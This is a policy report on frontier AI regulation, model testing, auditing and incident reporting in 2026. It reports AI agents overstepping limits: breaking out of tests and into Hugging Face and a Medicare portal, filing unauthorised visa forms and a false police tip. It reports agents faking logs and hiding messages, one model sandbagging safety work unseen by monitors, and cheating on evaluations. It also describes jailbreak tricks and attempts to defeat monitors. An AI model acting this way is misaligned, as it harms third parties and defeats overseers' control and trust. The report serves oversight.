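China's filing rules fit open models badly. Many of the country's best models are open-weight, and posting weights for download is arguably not a "service" to the Chinese public. If the developer also runs a chatbot on the model, that chatbot needs a filing, as does any public service that another Chinese company builds with the downloaded weights. The police ministry stressed in December that filing a base model does not exempt the companies that build on it. A user in Brazil or Germany who downloads the weights has no contact with the filing system. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to answer questions it was supposed to refuse.

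China controls the open models that its own public uses through a website or an app, but not the copies that circulate abroad. That is enough if the worry is domestic political speech, but it does nothing about a model that makes hacking easier everywhere.

The Chinese government has a strong reason not to restrict open releases. Chinese open models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to a study by MIT and Hugging Face that Ifeng cites. Wang said that China would keep encouraging open development.

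Some developers are limiting their releases anyway. In tests, MiniMax's new M4 model broke published encryption schemes and chained software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax left some of the model's abilities out of the public version and plans to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. DeepSeek has adopted a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes both as steps by the companies. The newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, but MiniMax's account of its own model is unflattering.

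### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks, one of which covers safety requirements for frontier models. The act calls these models "high-performance" AI and uses "high-impact" AI for sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring. A system can be both, in which case it must meet both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

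South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Under Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, the developer of a high-performance model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the country.

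AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts South Korea's maximum fine at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore normally be ordered to correct the problem, and fined only if it ignored the order. A large company may worry more about legal trouble with a government than about a $20,000 fine, and the ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service.

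The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for these small fines in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, so the first fines could come in late January 2027. AlgeriaTech says that only the fines are suspended and that officials can still investigate. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, and Yoo (2026) report that the ministry is generally deferring investigations too, except after serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. These accounts are compatible if the ministry has kept its power to investigate but has generally decided not to use it.

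Companies had asked for more, but the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Critics see little difference between delaying enforcement and suspending the duties. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The EU also waited a year before enforcing its duties, so a delay alone does not make a law ineffective, but the EU can now impose far larger fines than South Korea can.

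In its first year, the law has produced a help desk and guidelines, including one on the safety of advanced AI, but very little evidence about how developers behave under it.

The act requires developers to monitor incidents, but neither it nor its decree creates a channel for reporting them to the government. The closest thing is a voluntary guideline that asks banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisory authority immediately if an AI incident could spread through the financial system. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a rule for developers above the compute threshold, which might partly close this gap.

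### Twenty jurisdictions compared

That account of Korean reporting comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Four researchers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and one from The Future Society covered the EU and 19 countries. They left out the United States and China to study what governments do when other countries build the frontier models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the original texts, with AI assistance for much of the extraction. They recorded each relevant provision and each case where a full search found none. Outside experts then checked the results for each country.

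One paper found 101 relevant documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The table groups the countries by approach, following the paper's findings.

| Approach | Examples | What a frontier developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | European Union, South Korea | Assess and manage its models' risks |
| The state tests models by agreement | Japan, Canada, Britain | Nothing, unless it agrees to take part |
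| The state publishes test methods | Singapore, India | Nothing; it may use them if it likes |
| Existing regulators and public buyers set conditions | United Arab Emirates, Australia | Little directly; the rules fall mostly on those who use AI |
| Bills not yet passed | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Nothing until the bills become law |

Japan's oversight is stronger than the table suggests. It has no binding law aimed at general-purpose models, but an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to test their systems before release and again after major updates. Canada has less influence over developers. Another interviewee said its voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

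India is taking a different approach to incident reporting. Its cybersecurity agency already expects reports of certain attacks within six hours, and now includes attacks that use AI. But for a planned national database of AI incidents, the government has promised in its guidelines that reporting will carry no threat of penalty. That might bring in more honest reports, for the reasons Kolt and colleagues gave, but companies would also face no penalty for staying silent.

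Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, although two, France and Germany, are bound by the EU's. Binding duties are in force in the EU, Brazil and India, but Brazil's applies to courts that use AI and India's to online intermediaries. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Of the 27 reporting provisions the researchers found, 19 include no consequence for failing to report.

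The count includes only duties triggered by serious harm, so it would miss a rule about near misses. Much of the framework comes from the EU's AI Act, so the EU's top score is less surprising. The sample also excludes the United States, and therefore California's law. Even so, a developer that complies with EU and California law has met most of the world's binding incident duties for developers.

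### Tiers of readiness

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a second comparison, does include the United States and China among its 24 countries. The study was for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led it, with contributors from many organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT.

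The researchers used public documents up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They then used the answers to grade the country S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each of 22 indicators. For laws and policies, for example, a country with only a national strategy and ethical principles gets a C. A country with binding AI rules gets a B, or an A if there is also evidence that officials have acted on a specific product. An S also requires binding duties for general-purpose or generative models and at least one penalty or similar decision. The researchers count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and deliberately give no country an overall score or rank.

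| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | About a fifth |

Countries are better at writing standards than at finding out what has gone wrong. The first study found the same, using a different sample and different methods. The tiers are a weaker measure of quality. One of the 130 questions is whether a country requires approval, licensing or filing before deployment, and a country gets the same "yes" whether its filing system tests for political content or for help with biological weapons. A "no" may only mean that the researchers found no public document, which matters most for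 countries that publish little.

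## What can a safety review find out, and against what standard?

A safety review can show that a frontier model is able to do something dangerous, because the testers only have to see it happen. Showing that a model can't do it is much harder, so how far anyone should trust a reassuring result depends on what the testers could see, how long they had and what standard they applied.

### How CAISI and AISI test a model

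Reviews start with an agreement, because neither body can force a developer to take part. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had recently renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release. Officials can run some of these tests in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

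By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That count is not directly comparable with AISI's total of more than 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually through its own servers and often with some or all of the safeguards removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version would mostly measure how well it refuses. The safeguards need separate tests because a capable model's safety depends on them. In February AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) against the best-defended systems.

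Testers may have very little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days.

The tests cover several kinds of danger:

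- Hacking. AISI lets a model loose in a "cyber range", a simulated computer network, and records how far it gets with an attack.
- Biology and chemistry. AISI has tested whether AI agents that write software can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risk that it made in partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.
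- Loss of control. AISI has built tests of whether a model can copy itself or break out of a closed test environment. It also studies whether models would sabotage safety research.

Tests of loss of control have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. But what a model tends to do depends on the situation, so the rate in a simulation may be a poor guide to the rate in real use.

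After the tests, the reviewers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers got past safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed a request, and by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. The testing was useful without any legal power behind it, though it depended on a company that wanted to fix the problem.

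The public sees only part of this work. AISI has published detailed results for some leading models, and in July it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the White House kept the metrics in its testing framework secret, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but the public doesn't know how many led a company to change or delay a model. SecureWorld considers that number a better measure of CAISI's value than the total.

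Testing can also cause harm. During a routine AISI hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened the security of its tests.

### AISI's hardest network test

The best recent example of a clear finding comes from *Zero Energy*, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI built it with an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to take administrative control of the research area.

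Designers of older ranges planted a series of weaknesses for a model to find, but Zero Energy has no such planted route. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range.

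*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate in this setting is probably higher. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

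Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's many caveats. Several of them mean that an attack on a real company could be harder:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection software but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
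- A configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. The models had one narrow goal and did not have to stay hidden for weeks or do any damage once inside.

Other caveats suggest that the tests may understate the risk. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may matter more in practice than what they can do alone.

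The result therefore shows that these models can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help when nobody responds to the attack, but not how often they would succeed against a bank with a security team on duty. Officials could have said far less in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

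Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a different set of tests, which compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Both testers found a large improvement, but a government that relied on only one test could easily get the wrong impression of GPT-6 Astra's ability. Someone who read only AISI's result might think the model could break into almost anything, although it failed most of Irregular's hard challenges. Both models also did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

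### What access allows testers to conclude

Testers can have much more access than customers do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. Working inside the company gives testers even more access.

| Access | What testers can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Evidence that a model can do something dangerous |
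| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word | More precise measurements and better-aimed tests |
| White-box | See all the internal calculations and retrain the model | Abilities and behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| Embedded | Work with the company's live systems, staff and records | Evidence of whether the company's own controls work |

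With black-box access, testers can query a model but not inspect its internals. This is enough to prove that a danger exists, for example by getting the model to produce a working cyberattack. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have refused or been prompted poorly rather than lacked the ability. Reading the model's written reasoning can help testers distinguish these explanations, but that reasoning may omit the real cause of the failure.

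Testers with white-box access can also check whether a safeguard lasts. In October AISI studied protein-design models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing the data worked, but AISI found that the protection would not necessarily survive further training. For models with downloadable weights, whether the protection survives matters more than how the original version answers questions.

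Training records help too. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send requests to the model did not.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a big improvement and white-box access where a release decision depends on the result. They also want testers with deeper access to get more information about the model. Companies worry that testers could leak trade secrets or model weights, or misuse a version without safeguards. Those risks are real, and the usual remedies of vetting, logging and secure rooms take staff time on both sides.

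### Can testers manage with less access?

A company that refuses to show a model's internals could offer auditors other things instead, such as more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well such trades work. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources:

- access: how much of the model's internal calculation the probe could see;
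- data: how many queries it could use;
- compute: how large the probe itself was.

For each combination of access and number of queries, they recorded the best result that any of their probe designs achieved. Combinations with equally good results lie on a "level curve". If a curve includes one combination with little access and many queries and another with more access and few queries, an auditor with less access can reach the same accuracy by making more queries. If no number of extra queries can restore the accuracy lost by reducing access, that access is indispensable.

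| Audit task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small models | More queries and compute |
| Detect whether the developer swapped the model's real answer for another | 1,500 small models | Access to the internals |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Some access to the internals, with modest gains from queries and compute |

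An auditor who suspects that the developer is manipulating the evidence therefore has the strongest reason to insist on access to the model's internals. Ordinary queries would probably be enough to check whether the model treats different groups unfairly. However, when a probe was tested on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, more access sometimes did not improve its results, while more compute still did.

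None of the three tasks concerned weapons or hacking, and most of the models were tiny. The numbers are also minimums, since a better method might do more with the same resources. So a regulator can't use the results to work out how many queries would replace access to a frontier model, but the results are a good reason to negotiate over all three resources together. A law that guarantees auditors access but lets the company ration their queries could still leave them unable to do the work.

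### Working inside the company

However much access evaluators have to a model, they cannot learn from it whether the company's staff respond to security alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access similar to that of its own safety staff. Regulators already put inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

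There have been two trials. In March 2026 one employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August three people from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face.

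The investigation at OpenAI shows how the terms of a review can limit its conclusions. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They had no direct access to data from the infrastructure. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could describe what the records showed about the behaviour they were investigating, but could not run the model again to test an explanation. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

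Charnock and colleagues list seven things a company and its evaluators must settle: what to examine, how to gather information, when to visit, how long to stay, the legal terms, what to publish and whom to warn. They recommend starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They also recommend that evaluators be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive details from the report but not embarrassing ones, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The evaluators would take serious problems to the board and, if that failed, to the government.

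The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement. These commitments are voluntary, and a company could still choose friendly evaluators or keep evaluators away from its most sensitive project. The commitments are therefore worth much less without agreed terms on access and publication.

### What does a pass mean?

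A model passes a test of dangerous abilities when testers fail to make it do the dangerous task. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, a reviewer who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A criminal who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99). At GPT-6.2 Astra's price for Zero Energy, those 100 attempts would cost $16,800.

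A review's result also depends on how many tokens the model can use per attempt. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI estimates that allowed a model 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the lower limit, AISI would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure. AISI has since shown that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast it appears to grow.

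A model may also perform below its ability in a test. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the monitors had mostly missed this. Some models also detect that they are being tested. In April, AISI put an AI agent in a closed environment on its own research platform, and the agent identified the organisation it was in despite the precautions.

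Scores can also be too high. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in a badly hidden file has not shown that it can carry out the attack. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did, but no human can read everything in runs of 73 million tokens.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this.

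| Level | What it involves | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at the organisation | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
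| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Today's best audits reach only AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. They can be useful, but they don't rule out that the company hid something important. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by December 31 without saying what level of assurance they will pay for.

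A review's findings can also go out of date, because a company can change a model's instructions, give it new tools or loosen a safeguard without calling the result a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as void once those conditions change. They propose thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and continuous software monitoring of things that change quickly.

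### Who writes the standards?

Even with perfect measurements, a government needs a standard for how to test a model and a decision about how much risk to accept before it can judge whether the model is safe enough. Several bodies are working on testing standards, but their documents are at very different stages.

| Who writes it | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | How to measure the extra help a model gives its users | First draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027 |
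| NIST | Common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them | Draft, open for comment until December 18 |
| NIST, the NSA and CISA | Ten practices for handling incidents in training and testing | Published in October, voluntary |
| White House and NSA | Tests of hacking ability for the federal framework | Secret |
| European standards bodies | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Late |
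| EU Code of Practice | Testing and risk management for the largest models | In use, voluntary |
| Developers | The level of ability at which their own models need stronger protection | In use, different for each company |

The American drafts are recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared on November 24 and deals with "uplift", the difference between what people can do with a model and without it. Uplift is the central question for biological weapons, where a model that answers exam questions well may still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. The accord's auditors will start work before NIST can finish this guidance. NIST (2026) released the draft on terminology two weeks before the one on uplift. Testers need shared terms because two testers who mean different things by an "attack" can't compare their results.

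NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more developed. It sets out how organisations that train or test advanced agents should prepare for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, detect it, stop it and tell those affected. An auditor could turn much of this into a checklist, with items such as whether anyone has tested the monitors. The guidance doesn't set a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

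NIST is also building its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a system that grades models with exclusive data. If developers never see the questions, they can't train a model to answer them. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes either, so a secret test needs an independent expert to check it.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025. Developers of frontier models use the Code of Practice instead, so its vagueness about access matters.

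International standards don't fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that most were designed for AI with a single purpose. The usual method is to specify what a product is for, then look for ways that use could go wrong. The maker of a medical device can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use, and some of the worst dangers come from uses the developer never intended. Scientists also lack a stable consensus on many of the methods, so a standards body that moves too quickly might just formalize a bad test.

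That leaves companies to write many of the rules themselves. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before it released Astra, OpenAI wrote that its early tests could not rule out this level. The Zero Energy result fits the second condition well, since AISI gave the models a goal and no method. It is weaker evidence for the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network.

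Company standards have an advantage because the people who write them know the models and can revise the rules quickly, but those people can also weaken the rules quickly. Each company also has its own definitions, so a model rated "Critical" at one may get a milder rating at another. A shared standard would at least let governments compare models across companies.

### Why tests go out of date

AISI measures progress in hacking partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the longest tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that trend.

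If a tester designs a task four times as long as the best model can manage, the length that models can manage has to double twice before one can complete it. This takes 16 months at the older rate and 9.4 months at the newer one. At the newer rate, a tester who needs half a year to build and check the task would get less than four months of use from it.

AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models now solve it every time, so success alone no longer shows which is more capable. AISI can still compare their time and cost, and it can use the range to check whether other developers' models have caught up. It will need a harder network, perhaps with active defenders, to measure further progress by the most capable models.

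Old tests can still help show whether a model is dangerous. If a model can already break into a company's computer systems, officials can demand stronger safeguards without knowing exactly how much better it is than the last one. The problem arises when a law or a company's framework treats an easy test as proof of safety. A standard that names a particular test will become outdated when the test does, so it makes more sense to describe the danger and require testers to use methods strong enough to find it.

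### Auditors paid by the company they check

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. The auditor may therefore be lenient without lying, for example by accepting a narrow set of questions or describing a serious problem mildly. The danger is greater for frontier AI than for ordinary accounting because there are few clients. An auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left.

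Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between auditors and developers would have to wait before working on the same matters. Auditors would choose their own measurements instead of checking the ones the company prefers. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not negotiate its conclusions.

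They also want an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, so that none would be paid directly by the company it assesses. But the fund might assign an auditor who doesn't understand the company's systems, since few people currently do.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to a Commerce Department official. Either arrangement would help against careless audits but would not quickly increase the number of people with the skills to do good ones.

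Evaluators can lose independence for reasons other than money. Embedded evaluators learn far more than outsiders, but they share an office with the people they assess and may hope to work there one day. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Using both would let outsiders check some of what the insiders report.

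Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies, but they face other pressures. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. CAISI had no permanent legal standing when it signed its new agreements in May. The administration had recently pushed out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Officials had a fair reason to worry about a conflict of interest, but they were also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. A director who can lose the job that easily may hesitate to publish a result the White House dislikes.

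## Have reporting duties caught the incidents of 2026?

Reporting duties have mostly not caught the incidents of 2026. During the year, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers and sent false information to government offices. California and the EU already required incident reports, but the public learned of these events from the companies, the victims, government testers and outside researchers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that the rules have "important gaps". Three of the incidents are documented well enough to show where the gaps are.

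### Hugging Face

In June and July, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might store the answers to the test.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. It has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. After an outage on July 4, its staff found that agents had broken into one of the company's own software repositories and were leaving each other messages there. They fixed the weakness by July 6, thought the problem was over and resumed training. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two days later the agents were coordinating again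 by another route.

According to Hugging Face's report, as cited by the blogger Dubach, the first recorded action of the campaign came on July 9, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on July 11, and the company shut them out on July 13. By then they had taken about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face told law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

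OpenAI (2026) identified its models as the source on July 21. It wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but that the company connected its test with the breach only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials. On August 26 it released a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report.

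### The Medicare portal

On June 19 another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

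OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on September 24 that Anthony Albanese had then described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it.

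The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Australia, and the government took nine more to inform the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in telling Australia. OpenAI told Services Australia it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, which may be why it didn't hurry. But in the meantime, the portal could have stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

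### Visa forms and a murder tip

Anthropic's incident did the least damage. One of its test models filed a visa application on the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic found out in late September, told the department on October 8 and published a report late on October 9, according to Curi and colleagues.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted another form to the Philadelphia police, a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description in the area" and included no name or contact details. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, also reports that models exploited simple software flaws to run commands on other people's systems and got around limits on access to data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That is probably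 fair, although a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time.

### The cases under three sets of rules

The table applies California's SB 53, the EU's rules and the introduced version of the FRONTIER Act to each case. The bill is not law, so its column is hypothetical. Deadlines run from the latest date on which the company could have first learned of the incident: July 21 for Hugging Face, August 12 for Medicare and September 30 for Anthropic.

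| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials. If the deception category applied: 15 days, by August 5 | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days under the Code, by July 26. OpenAI did notify the EU | Reportable as loss of control: 72 hours, by July 24 |
| Medicare portal | Not reportable: no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no known deception of OpenAI | Doubtful, since the breach was small and outside the EU. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach: by August 17 | Probably reportable as loss of control: by August 15 |
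| Visa forms and police tip | Not reportable: no death, injury or catastrophic harm | Probably not reportable: no serious harm or serious breach | Unclear. If it counted as loss of control of a frontier model: by October 3 |

**California.** Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was clearly right about the three categories of incident that require harm. It is less clear whether the breach fell under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

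SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The remaining condition is that the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that falsify records while breaking into another company could reasonably meet that condition. But the developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state can question the decision only if it learns of the incident from another source.

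Legislators deliberately made the definition narrow. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists one amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and another that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's original bill would have covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model's escape, even if no one had been hurt. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's law also uses that definition, so the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will give officials earlier reports of the same few incidents.

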